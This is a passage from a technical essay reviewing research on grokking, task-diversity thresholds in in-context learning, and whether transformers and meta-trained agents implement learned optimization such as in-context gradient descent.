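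In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) proved a closely related result. The network first follows the path it would take without weight decay, and the slow drift starts after a time proportional to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the strength of weight decay. In one experiment, they hid half the entries of a 20×20 table of numbers built from three underlying patterns. Their model soon fitted the visible entries using many patterns. Much later, the drift removed all but three and recovered the hidden entries.

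Neither theorem covers the networks in the main grokking experiments. Musat's theorem assumes a squared-error loss, and the other excludes classifiers that can separate the training data perfectly, because their weights would grow forever without weight decay. Both theorems also describe a local process, which can stop at a solution that has a smaller norm than nearby solutions but not the smallest norm overall. Musat's later theorem, which links small weights to short programs, applies only to solutions with the smallest norm overall.

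A smaller norm does not necessarily give better answers either. Boursier and colleagues point out that their theorem does not imply better performance on new data. In the two-weight example, 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number". If that were the true rule, $(0, 2)$ would already be correct, and weight decay would move the weights away from it.

### Grokking without weight decay

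Weight decay helps networks generalise but is not essential. Power and colleagues' networks needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most other changes to training, but their division example used none. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation.

In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025), Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues traced many such failures to rounding errors. After a network has fitted its training data, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing its answers. Eventually the right answer's logit is so much larger than the others that the computer rounds its probability to 1. The loss for that example is then zero, and the part of the gradient that would raise the right answer's logit disappears. When Prieto and colleagues replaced the function that converts logits into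 probabilities with one less prone to this error, the networks grokked without regularisation, while their weight norms rose substantially.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) tested the norm's role more directly by rescaling the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Networks still grokked at a wide range of norms, so the norm does not have to fall, but holding it 10% higher roughly doubled the delay before grokking. Grokking at a constant norm is compatible with the efficiency account, because a circuit that produces more confidence per unit of norm also gives a lower loss when the total norm is fixed.

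It is less clear what favours the general circuit when nothing penalises large weights. Varma and colleagues call their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, and speculate that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau, 2025) reports grokking with penalties that favour properties other than a small sum of squared weights, such as having few non-zero weights, on problems where a solution with that property generalises.

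Another experiment suggests that the critical dataset size is even less fixed. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) found that networks trained on 20% of an arithmetic table modulo 107 failed to generalise. Networks that also learned to match the output probabilities of a network that had already grokked the same operation modulo 113 did generalise, even without weight decay and with rising norms. Those probabilities carry more information than the correct answers alone, so the number of examples understates how much information the successful networks had.

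The amount of weight decay still affects grokking in practice. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports ten runs at each strength of weight decay for a network of about 12,000 weights learning addition modulo 10. Two of the ten runs grokked with no weight decay, and nine did at a strength of 0.1. None did at 1.0, because the penalty was too strong for the network to learn.

The training procedure also affects how a network implements the general method. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied addition modulo 31 in networks with 256 neurons in their first hidden layer. Ordinary training concentrated the trigonometric method in the equivalent of about 154 of those neurons. When the researchers gave every neuron a learning signal of equal size, the same method spread over about 254, and accuracy on new sums fell by only about two percentage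 points. A learned search might likewise be compact under one training procedure and spread out, and so harder to find, under another.

### From modular addition to learned search

These networks replace stored answers with a general rule, which they compute directly rather than by search. The network first computes the angle of the sum. Its last step scores all 113 possible answers and selects the highest, which only translates that angle into a symbol. Nearly every classifier scores its possible answers this way, so counting this step as search would make nearly all of them learned optimizers.

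The effect of dataset size probably carries over, because it depends on memorising becoming less efficient as the number of answers to store grows. Experiments on in-context learning find similar thresholds in the number of training tasks. But a larger dataset only discourages memorising. A network trained on many mazes could replace its table of answers with a heuristic rather than a general solution, and the grokking experiments provide little evidence about which it would learn. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation assumes there are no circuits between the fast, inefficient memorising ones and the slow, efficient general ones. They expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits with a wide range of speeds and efficiencies. A maze heuristic that is right at 92% of junctions is an intermediate solution of a kind that modular addition seems to lack.

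A search circuit might also form slowly while the training score is already good, so testing a network early could miss it. However, the trigonometric method can improve gradually because each added frequency helps separate the right answer from the others. If a partly formed search circuit does not improve the network's answers, longer training would not be enough to produce a complete one.

It is harder to say whether weight decay would favour search. A one-layer transformer can add two numbers modulo 113, but a feedforward network would have to repeat the weights for a flood-fill search across its layers, which could make the search less efficient, in Varma and colleagues' sense, than a heuristic. Modular addition also needs so few consecutive steps that these experiments can't show how a limit on serial depth affects the outcome.

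If the efficiency account extends to search, a network that learned to search by training on many mazes, and then continued training on only a few of them, should eventually go back to storing routes. It would still solve every maze in the smaller set, so only a test on other mazes would reveal the change.

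## Experiments on task diversity and in-context learning

The 2019 argument is about how many different tasks a network sees, whereas the grokking experiments varied how many examples it saw of one task. Experiments on in-context learning, where a network adapts to new tasks without any change to its weights, test the argument more directly.

In most of these experiments, researchers draw $D$ tasks at random from a family and keep that set fixed throughout training. Each training sequence contains fresh examples of one task from the set, and the network has to predict each answer from the examples before it. The researchers then test the network on unseen tasks from the same family. They can change $D$ without changing the total number of training sequences, which lets them separate the effect of task diversity from the effect of the amount of data.

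### The memorising and generalising predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compares networks trained on three families of tasks with two ideal predictors. In the simplest family, each task is an urn that holds balls of $m$ colours in fixed proportions. Given the colours of balls drawn with replacement from one urn, the network predicts the next colour.

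The memorising predictor has a prior that covers only the $D$ training urns. If $w_d^{(k)}$ is the proportion of colour $k$ in urn $d$, and $n_j$ is the number of balls of colour $j$ so far, it gives colour $k$ the probability

$$p_M(k) = \frac{\sum_d w_d^{(k)} L_d}{\sum_d L_d}, \qquad L_d = \prod_j \big(w_d^{(j)}\big)^{n_j}.$$

Here $L_d$ is the probability that urn $d$ would produce the balls drawn so far. The generalising predictor has a prior over the whole family, in which every possible mix of colours is equally likely. After $n$ balls, its prediction is just a count with one imaginary ball of each colour added:

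$$p_G(k) = \frac{n_k + 1}{n + m}.$$

Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After three reds and a blue from the first urn, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 0.76 and the generalising predictor gives it 0.67. The memorising predictor is closer to the true value of 0.80 because it assigns probability to only the two training urns. But after 52 reds and 48 blues from a new urn that is half red, the generalising predictor gives red a probability of 0.52, while the memorising predictor gives it 0.80. The memorising predictor still assigns probability to only the training urns, and these draws are 256 times as likely from the first as from the second.

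The memorising predictor therefore has to infer from the context which of the training urns stored in its weights applies. It weights the candidates by how well they fit, which is closer to search in the narrow sense than counting balls is, though it averages the candidates instead of selecting one. So a network that switches from memorising to generalising has not necessarily started to search. Whether the general solution to a harder family of tasks is itself an optimizer is a separate question.

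Linear regression is a harder family. Each task is a hidden list of numbers, $w$, and each example is an input $x$ with an output $y = w \cdot x$ plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the entries of $w$ come from a standard bell curve, the generalising predictor is a classical method called ridge regression,

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y,$$

where $X$ and $y$ now hold all the inputs and outputs so far. The $\sigma^2$ term keeps the estimate close to zero until there are enough examples to justify a larger one. The memorising predictor averages the $D$ stored vectors instead, giving each $w_d$ a weight proportional to

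$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w_d \cdot x_j)^2\Big).$$

### The first diversity thresholds

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled the pixels with a random linear transformation and shuffled the labels. A transformer saw a series of labelled images and had to label the next image.

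With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and did as well on the first image of a sequence as on the last. With more tasks, it improved during the sequence, but only on tasks from the training set, which suggests that it was using the examples to identify the task. The transformer also improved on new tasks once it had trained on enough of them, which meant at least $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. By then it could learn from pictures of clothes, although it had trained only on digits. After 99 examples, it labelled the hundredth clothing picture correctly 62% of the time, compared with 51% for a network updated by ordinary gradient descent after each example.

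More tasks did not always help. Before the transformer learned to generalise, its loss could stay almost flat for a long time, about 35,000 steps in one case. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, so some networks with very many tasks had neither memorised nor generalised when training ended at 50,000 steps. Kirsch and colleagues removed the plateau by using the same label order for a fraction of every batch. That gave the network something easy to memorise, and generalisation followed. Reachability matters here because the general solution was available throughout, but training reached it much sooner by first learning an easier one.

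Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) report in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that Stephanie Chan and colleagues (2022) found that in-context learning in a toy setting required rare classes and "burstiness", meaning that related items come in clusters. Both plausibly make the context more useful, since a network has few chances to memorise a rare class, and a cluster puts relevant examples in the context.

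Raventós and colleagues used linear regression with eight hidden numbers and up to 16 examples per sequence. They could calculate both ideal predictors, the memorising one and ridge regression, so they could measure how close a network came to each. Their main network was an eight-layer transformer that represented each token by 128 numbers and was trained on 128 million sequences. With up to about 64 training tasks, it closely matched the memorising predictor. With more tasks, it gradually moved towards ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising predictor.

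They then gave the network more sequences from the same tasks. The extra data made it more like the memorising predictor when there were up to $2^{14}$ (16,384) tasks, and more like ridge regression when there were $2^{15}$ (32,768) or more. The threshold was lower, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, for a smaller network with four layers and 64 numbers per token. Weight decay also lowered the threshold, as we would expect from the grokking results, but it made the predictions less accurate.

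Above the threshold, the networks ended with a higher training loss than the memorising predictor would have had. One possible explanation is that they were memorising the tasks but could not store so many precisely. Raventós and colleagues tested this by replacing each task stored in the memorising predictor with a cloud of similar ones, choosing the cloud width that worked best on new tasks. The network still did better than this modified predictor. The threshold also roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of hidden numbers, from 8 to 16 to 32, whereas the number of tasks needed to cover the whole space grows exponentially. Both results are evidence that the network had learned a general method rather than a rough copy of its training set.

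### Loss against complexity

The memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, so it is not obvious why training should ever settle on the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a three-part derivation that treats training as Bayesian inference between the two predictors.

First, the learner starts with a preference for simple predictors. The prior probability of predictor $Q$ is proportional to $2^{-K(Q)^\beta}$, where $K(Q)$ is its description length and $\beta$ allows for the difference between a short program and one that is easy for a transformer to implement. To estimate $K$, the researchers compressed the code and data for each predictor. The memorising predictor's description includes a table of all $D$ tasks, so it grows with $D$.

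Second, evidence for the memorising predictor accumulates. Let $\Delta L(D)$ be the generalising predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorising predictor's. Each sequence that the learner fully uses adds $\Delta L(D)$ to the log odds for memorising.

Third, networks use their data less efficiently than an ideal Bayesian learner. Their loss typically approaches its final level as $A/N^\alpha$, where $N$ is now the number of training steps. Adding this up over all the steps gives a total proportional to $N^{1-\alpha}$, so the derivation counts the data as $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$ fully used sequences. The log odds for memorising are then

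$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \ln 2\,\big[K_M(D)^\beta - K_G(D)^\beta\big].$$

The predicted output is a weighted average of the two predictors, with a weight of $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$ on the memorising one.

The formula has three free parameters, $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. For each choice of architecture and task settings, Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on between 4 and 4,096 tasks and fitted the parameters to 80% of the combinations of $N$ and $D$. Across 72 sets of runs, the formula predicted the networks' outputs without using their weights, with an average $R^2$ of 0.97 for regression, a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns and an agreement of 0.92 for a classification task.

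The formula also explains why generalisation can appear first and fade later, which researchers call transient generalisation. Early in training there is little evidence, so the simpler predictor has the advantage. The evidence for memorising keeps growing, while the complexity penalty stays the same. The switch comes when $\eta = 0$, at

$$N^* = \left[\frac{\ln 2\,\big(K_M^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

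For illustration, let $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$. Suppose that each time the number of tasks quadruples, the complexity penalty doubles and the difference in loss halves.

| Tasks ($D$) | Complexity penalty | Difference in loss ($\Delta L$) | Steps before the switch ($N^*$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 20 | 0.2 | 10,000 |
| 64 | 40 | 0.1 | 160,000 |
| 256 | 80 | 0.05 | 2,560,000 |

With 64 tasks, the log odds for memorising are −30 at 10,000 steps, 0 at 160,000 and +10 at 250,000. A researcher would therefore conclude that 64 tasks are enough for generalisation if training stopped at 100,000 steps, but not if it stopped at 250,000. In the urn experiments, the time before the switch did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks, though in the two longest cases the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula predicts.

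This order is the reverse of the one in grokking, and the difference comes from the loss. In the arithmetic experiments, both solutions got every training answer right, whereas here the memorising predictor has a lower loss on the training tasks, even on fresh sequences, because knowing the possible tasks helps when examples are few.

Wurgaft and colleagues also dispute the claim that networks above the diversity threshold only get closer to the generalising predictor as training continues. In their urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such drift when they trained small regression networks for up to two million steps. But they used a different family of tasks, and their learning rate shrank during training, which could have hidden a slow change. If the loss-complexity account is right, the diversity threshold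 depends partly on how long the networks are trained.

The account has weaknesses. The length of compressed Python code is a crude measure of how simple a predictor is for a transformer, as the paper acknowledges. In the derivation, $\gamma$ depends on a predictor's loss, which changes with $D$, but the final formula treats $\gamma$ as constant. The fitted $\beta$ also fell as the networks got wider, so wider networks behaved as if complexity mattered less, and they memorised more. The formula describes that effect without explaining it. A close match between the formula and a network's outputs also does not show that the network contains two separate predictors.

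### A race between circuits

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internal workings of transformers in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences from $K$ different Markov chains, each with ten symbols. Each chain was a separate task. In a Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one.

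A network can use such a sequence in two ways. In the sequence A B A C A B A, the symbol A makes up four-sevenths of the total, so a network that used only overall frequencies would predict another A. A network that used pairs of neighbouring symbols would find that A has led to B twice and C once, and would predict B. Either kind of information can also serve to identify one of the training chains, whose probabilities the network then retrieves from its weights. That gives four strategies:

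| Strategy | Information from the sequence | Source of the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Frequency of each symbol | The frequencies themselves |
| 2-Gen | Pairs of neighbouring symbols | What followed the current symbol earlier |
| 1-Mem | Frequency of each symbol | Stored probabilities for the chain it identifies |
| 2-Mem | Pairs of neighbouring symbols | Stored probabilities for the chain it identifies |

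Core Francisco Park and colleagues had reported these four phases in 2024. Every network starts with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, it moves to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem, without ever learning to predict new chains well. With more than 94, it jumps abruptly to 2-Gen, the best general strategy. If there are fewer than about 7,000 chains, it later switches to 2-Mem, so generalisation is transient. With more than 7,000, it apparently stays with 2-Gen.

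Gibson and colleagues argue that the threshold at 94 comes from a race. The 2-Gen circuit takes about the same time to form however many chains there are, whereas memorising takes longer as chains are added. To see why the leader tends to win outright, suppose that the network's prediction mixes those of two circuits,

$$\hat{\pi} = \theta\,\hat{\pi}_a + (1-\theta)\,\hat{\pi}_b.$$

If circuit $a$ gives the right symbol a higher probability than circuit $b$ does, training raises $\theta$. The learning signal is proportional to $\theta$ for circuit $a$ and to $1-\theta$ for circuit $b$, so at $\theta = 0.9$ circuit $b$'s signal is multiplied by only 0.1. A small early lead for one circuit can therefore grow until the other almost stops learning, even if the other would have ended up with a lower loss.

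Two interventions support this explanation. When the researchers slowed learning in a part of the 2-Gen circuit, without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. They also trained 64 networks with 94 chains from different random starts. Some switched to 2-Gen fairly early, others had not switched after 50,000 steps, and few fell in between.

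These results are hard to explain by loss and complexity alone. Slowing one circuit's learning moved the threshold, even though it changes neither the loss of the two ideal predictors nor the length of their descriptions. The formula could account for this only if its fitted parameters changed. The race determines whether a general solution appears during training, but below 7,000 chains the network ends up memorising either way.

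The threshold near 7,000 seems to reflect how much the network can store. The figure is an estimate because training long enough to observe the threshold directly is impractical. Gibson and colleagues measured how long 2-Gen lasted before memorising took over and found that the time grew roughly as $(7000 - K)^{-2}$. By that formula, 2-Gen lasts about 36 times as long with 6,000 chains as with 1,000. A separate estimate, based on the fraction of chains the networks memorised, gave a limit of about 5,000.

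To find the cause of the limit, they built a simplified version of the memorising circuit. Its capacity grew roughly exponentially with the number of values it used to represent a chain. Removing one layer from the part that turns this representation into predictions cut its capacity by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the part that reads the sequence made almost no difference. So the network can probably tell more chains apart than it can store and retrieve.

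The two pair-based strategies use different circuits. For 2-Gen, the network forms an induction head, which here is a pair of attention layers. The first layer passes information about each symbol to the next position, and the second finds positions just after an earlier copy of the current symbol and predicts the symbol there. For 2-Mem, the network averages information about all neighbouring pairs into one list of numbers, a "task vector", which later layers convert into stored probabilities. When the researchers replaced one chain's task vector with another's, the network predicted according to the chain that supplied the new vector. This is direct evidence that the network identifies a stored task and uses it to predict.

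The task vector could also generalise. When the researchers blocked the induction head, networks with enough room in the task vector still went through all four phases. Quite different circuits can therefore produce the same general behaviour, so a good score on new tasks is not enough to identify the mechanism.

### How different the tasks are

Task diversity depends on how much the tasks differ as well as how many there are. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* that earlier experiments had varied only the number of tasks, and had drawn the new test tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In their own experiments, they used linear regression with ten hidden numbers and treated each task as a point on a sphere. The training tasks came from a cap containing every point within an angle $\phi$ of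 one pole, while the test tasks could come from anywhere on the sphere.

When $\phi$ was below about 120°, the networks did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Above 120°, they did about equally well everywhere. The transition moved to about 135° when the examples were noisy. It stayed near 120° for networks with two, three or ten layers, and also when tasks had more or fewer hidden numbers. The last result is surprising because the fraction of the sphere that a given angle covers depends on the dimension. A 120° cap covers 75% of an ordinary sphere but about 94% of one in ten dimensions, so the fraction of possible tasks covered in training cannot determine the threshold.

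With only a few examples, specialised networks trained on caps of up to about 90° made better predictions inside the cap than ordinary least squares, the standard general-purpose method. Prior knowledge is more valuable when the set of tasks is narrow, so it makes sense that training on such a set produces a specialised solution.

Goddard and colleagues then varied the spread and the number of tasks together, using 120 combinations with between 4 and 2,048 tasks. With too few tasks, the networks failed on new ones even inside the cap. With many tasks from a narrow cap, they generalised inside it but not beyond. They generalised to the whole sphere only when there were many tasks and these were widely spread. A network can therefore pass the usual test, on new tasks from the training distribution, with a solution that works only in the region the training tasks came from.

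The tasks the network will face later also matter. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on linear regression. Adding more training tasks lowered the error when the test tasks resembled the training tasks, but could raise it when the test tasks lay along directions that were weak in the training tasks. A likely reason for the increase is that training on more tasks teaches the network more precisely which directions to discount.

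### Comparison with the 2019 prediction

As the number of tasks grows, networks rely less on what they have stored about particular tasks, which fits the central prediction from 2019 well. The change can be sudden. The 2019 formula allows for this if the general solution has an initial overhead, but competition between circuits can also cause it, so suddenness alone is weak evidence for the formula.

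Longer training did not move the tie in the earlier worked example, but here, with a moderate number of tasks, it can turn a network that generalises back into one that memorises. The formula misses this effect because it does not account for the order in which solutions form, or for a memorising solution that forms slowly but ends with a lower loss. Testing a network too late can therefore miss a general solution, as can testing too early.

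The experiments give some support to both sides of the dispute over whether larger networks favour search or heuristics. Kirsch and colleagues found that a network had to be large enough to generalise at all, and that success depended more on its working memory for the sequence than on its number of weights. Once networks can generalise, extra capacity often helps them memorise. The larger regression network needed about eight times as many tasks as the smaller one to cross the threshold, though widening it further had no effect.

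The spread of tasks matters for how we count instances when an environment varies at several levels. The sphere experiments varied the levels separately, much as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested, and showed that the number of tasks and their spread have separate effects. In regression, a researcher can measure both exactly. But as Raventós and colleagues note, it isn't clear how to divide internet text into tasks, so we can't determine whether a language model is above or below a threshold of 8,192 or 32,768 tasks.

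## Whether in-context learners run an optimization procedure

In the task-diversity experiments, the networks' predictions came to match those of ridge regression, which finds the coefficients that best fit the examples while penalizing large coefficients. These coefficients solve an optimization problem, so the networks behave as if they optimize. But a network could make the same predictions by improving a guess step by step, evaluating a formula, or applying a rule already worked out during training, and predictions alone rarely show which method it uses.

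### Agents that learn within an episode

The question came up early in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training adjusts its weights to increase its reward. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained recurrent networks on long series of related tasks. At each step, the networks received their previous action and the resulting reward as inputs. The team then froze the weights and tested the networks on new tasks, many of which were bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines, or "arms", with unknown payoffs.

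In episodes of 100 choices between two arms, the frozen network outperformed two standard algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, but did worse than an optimal method based on Gittins indices. Without the reward as an input, it did no better than chance.

A harder version had eleven arms and only five choices. One arm gave a reward of 5, nine gave 1, and the last gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which arm gave 5. Trying the ten ordinary arms in turn until one gives 5, then staying with it, earns 11 on average. Choosing the informative arm first, then the arm it identifies, earns about 20.6, and the network learned to do this.

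Wang and colleagues concluded that the network had learned "a second, quite separate RL procedure", which ran in its activations. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) reached a similar result at about the same time in *RL²*. In their account, the weights encode a learning algorithm and the activations store its progress on the current task. Hubinger and colleagues later described these two papers as the closest existing research had come to producing learned optimizers, but did not claim that either had produced one.

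Rohin Shah objected, in a forum discussion of this work, that basic theory predicts the results. If an agent can't see which arm is best, the best policy has to depend on what has happened so far, so any well-trained agent will seem to learn during the episode. Shah accepted that the learning happens in the activations, but argued that one can't tell from good behaviour whether the network searches or has stored what to do in each situation.

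In a bandit task, a network may need to store very little to act on Gittins indices. An arm's index depends only on that arm's past successes and failures. In an episode of 20 choices with payoffs of 0 or 1, an arm can have only 210 different records before the last choice. A network could therefore store a table of 210 scores and pick the arm with the higher score, without running the optimization needed to calculate the scores.

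One of Wang and colleagues' tasks seemed to call for planning. Action 1 led to place A 75% of the time and to place B otherwise, while action 2 had the opposite odds. In each episode, one place gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose the agent takes action 2, happens to land in A, and gets a reward. An agent that repeats rewarded actions would choose action 2 again, but one that plans would switch to action 1, which is more likely to lead back to A.

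The network behaved like the agent that thinks ahead, and neuroscientists often interpret this pattern as planning. However, the odds of each action leading to each place were the same in every episode. The network could therefore keep track of which place was giving rewards and apply a stored rule, such as "if A is giving rewards, take action 1". Wang and colleagues suspect that their network acts without planning, by representing the situation in a suitable way.

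Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, studied meta-trained networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks for which they could calculate the best possible behaviour. The networks matched it almost exactly. They then trained a small extra network to translate the first network's internal state into the optimal agent's state. When the task is to predict coin tosses, for example, the optimal agent's state is the number of heads and tails so far. The outputs calculated from the translated states closely matched the first network's own.

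Translating in the other direction worked less well, probably because the networks store more than they need. For example, heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts but may leave a network in different states. In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks also translated well. A large random network probably gives each history its own state, and a flexible translator can recover the counts from that state. The match in outputs is more informative, because a network has to learn how to act on the counts.

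These results fit Shah's interpretation. The network keeps a running summary of the past and applies a rule to it, so its computation is amortised in Millidge's sense. But the tasks made this kind of solution likely, since a few numbers can summarise everything relevant. Mikulik and colleagues say that networks may learn other kinds of solution when the optimal policy is unattainable.

Another participant in the forum discussion doubted that the maze-solving agent trained by Duan's team could find exits quickly without something like search. Shah replied that if "search" covers all fast learning, any generally intelligent policy is a learned optimizer by definition. In that case, no experiment could make learned optimizers seem more or less likely.

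### A gradient step in one attention layer

Regression allows a more direct test, because researchers can write down weights that carry out an optimization step and compare them with the trained weights.

Suppose the context contains examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and the network has to predict $y$ for a new input $x_q$. It could fit a small inner model, $\hat{y} = wx$, where $w$ is a number in the network's activations rather than one of its weights. The inner loss is

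$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i (y_i - w x_i)^2.$$

Starting from a guess $w_0$, one step of gradient descent gives

$$w_1 = w_0 + \eta\sum_i (y_i - w_0 x_i)\,x_i,$$

and the prediction for the new input becomes

$$w_1 x_q = w_0 x_q + \sum_i \underbrace{\eta\,(y_i - w_0 x_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{x_i}_{\text{key}}\;\underbrace{x_q}_{\text{query}}.$$

A linear attention layer computes exactly the sum on the right. An attention layer computes a key and a value for each token in the context, and a query for the token it is updating. It multiplies the query by each key to get a match score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds up the results. Linear attention omits softmax, the function that standard attention first applies to the scores to make them positive and sum to 1.

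Suppose the true rule is $y = 2x$ and the two examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4). The new input is 3, the first guess is $w_0 = 0$, and $\eta = 0.1$.

| Example | Value | Match score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2.4 |

The layer adds 0.6 and 2.4 to the initial prediction of 0 and outputs 3. Ordinary gradient descent gives the same result, since $w_1 = 0.1 \times (1 \times 2 + 2 \times 4) = 1$ and $1 \times 3 = 3$. The right answer is 6, so one step covers half the distance. The layer computes only the effect of $w_1$ on the prediction, without storing $w_1$ itself.

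### Comparing trained networks with the construction

A construction like this shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find others. In 2022, Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained attention-only transformers on simple regression tasks. In some cases the trained weights matched the construction, and in others the network's predictions closely resembled those of gradient descent.

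Those networks had trained specifically to solve regression problems from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a more natural objective, predicting the next item in a sequence. In the simplest version, each item is a list of numbers produced by multiplying the previous list by a matrix $W$ and adding a little noise. Every sequence has its own random $W$, so a network can't reach the lowest loss by memorising one matrix. It has to estimate $W$ from the sequence. The corresponding inner loss is

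$$L_t(\Phi) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=2}^{t} \|s_i - \Phi s_{i-1}\|^2,$$

where $s_i$ is the item at position $i$, $t$ is the latest position and $\Phi$ is the current estimate of $W$.

The evidence is clearest for a single layer of linear attention whose inputs already paired each item with the one before it. After training, its weights matched the predicted pattern almost exactly, and its loss matched that of one gradient step with the best step size and starting guess.

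With six layers, the weights were still highly regular. Replacing the 3,200 parameters in each attention head with a 16-parameter expression barely changed the test loss. The researchers say this expression is hard to interpret as an optimization algorithm, so they used probes and found that the next item became easier to read from the activations with each layer and with longer contexts.

Standard transformers, with softmax attention and ordinary inputs, gave similar results. The first attention layer learned to combine each item with the previous one, which gives later layers the input–output pairs they need for regression. When the items contained enough numbers, the researchers could replace any one of the later attention layers with linear attention with little loss in performance. As the context grew longer, the error of networks with three and seven layers fell almost exactly as it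 does for three and seven steps of an optimizer that the researchers had tuned to perform well, not to imitate the network.

The success of the linear replacements counts against the explanation that the models use only induction heads on these tasks. An induction head predicts whatever followed earlier items like the current one, and it needs the softmax to pick out the best matches. Its predictions also get worse as the items contain more numbers, whereas least-squares fitting, which minimises the inner loss directly, is barely affected.

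One mistake the networks made is especially good evidence that they run an optimization procedure. Von Oswald and colleagues gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, written as $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \ldots$ The networks improved as they received more examples, although they had never trained on such problems. But their first layer joined every pair of neighbours, including each $y$ with the unrelated $x$ after it. An explicit least-squares program given the same overlapping pairs had a similar error curve, with error rising before it fell. The networks did much better when the researchers added a trained separator token between examples.

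The evidence for the deeper networks is still indirect, because the right answer should become easier to read from later layers in any network that refines its prediction layer by layer. A stronger test would find the activations that represent the current $\Phi$, change them, and check whether the following layers continue to descend from the new value.

### Second-order methods and Bayesian estimates

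Several algorithms could produce the same fit. In the two-example problem, the exact answer is $w = \sum x_iy_i / \sum x_i^2 = 10/5 = 2$. The attention layer above can compute the 10 but not divide by 5. Gradient descent gets closer to the effect of that division with every step. A second-order method also uses the curvature of the loss, which is the 5 in this case. One such method approximates $1/5$ by repeating Newton's update, $z \leftarrow z(2 - 5z)$, and then multiplies by 10. Starting from $z = 0.1$, the predictions for $x_q = 3$ are:

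| Estimate | Gradient descent | Newton's update |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 5.63 |
| 4 | 5.63 | 5.98 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error with each update, whereas Newton's method squares the relative error. The first two estimates are the same for both methods, so it may not be possible to tell them apart in very shallow networks. It should be possible with a few more layers, if each layer performs one update.

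Von Oswald and colleagues' account of deep networks is already partly second-order. With longer lists of numbers, the curvature is a matrix, and some directions need much larger steps than others. They propose an algorithm that uses most of its layers to approximate the inverse of this matrix, then takes a single gradient step. If the inverse were exact, that step would reach the minimum. Probing the trained networks also revealed signs of this, so the networks seem to reshape the problem while lowering the loss.

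Mathematical results also support a modified form of gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) proves that for one layer of linear attention trained on random regression problems, the best weights carry out a step of preconditioned gradient descent, which rescales the gradient to suit the data. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) analyses how one layer trains on sequences like von Oswald's. Under a certain condition on the data, but not in general, the trained layer carries out one step of ordinary gradient descent on the least-squares loss.

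Another interpretation is that the network makes a Bayesian estimate directly. If $W$ and the noise both come from normal distributions, the most probable $W$ is the ridge regression estimate, which a program can find without gradient descent. In one dimension, the program only has to keep running totals of $x_iy_i$ and $x_i^2$, add a constant to the second, and divide the first by the result. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves describe their networks as performing Bayesian inference. Both interpretations give the same answer, so only evidence about the intermediate steps can favour one over the other.

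### An objective that the network can't change

A network that carries out a gradient step may not count as an optimizer. Commenters disagreed about this on *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, a forum post about the 2022 work. One, davidad, considered the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice", while another, nostalgebraist, thought calling such a network an optimizer was "vacuous".

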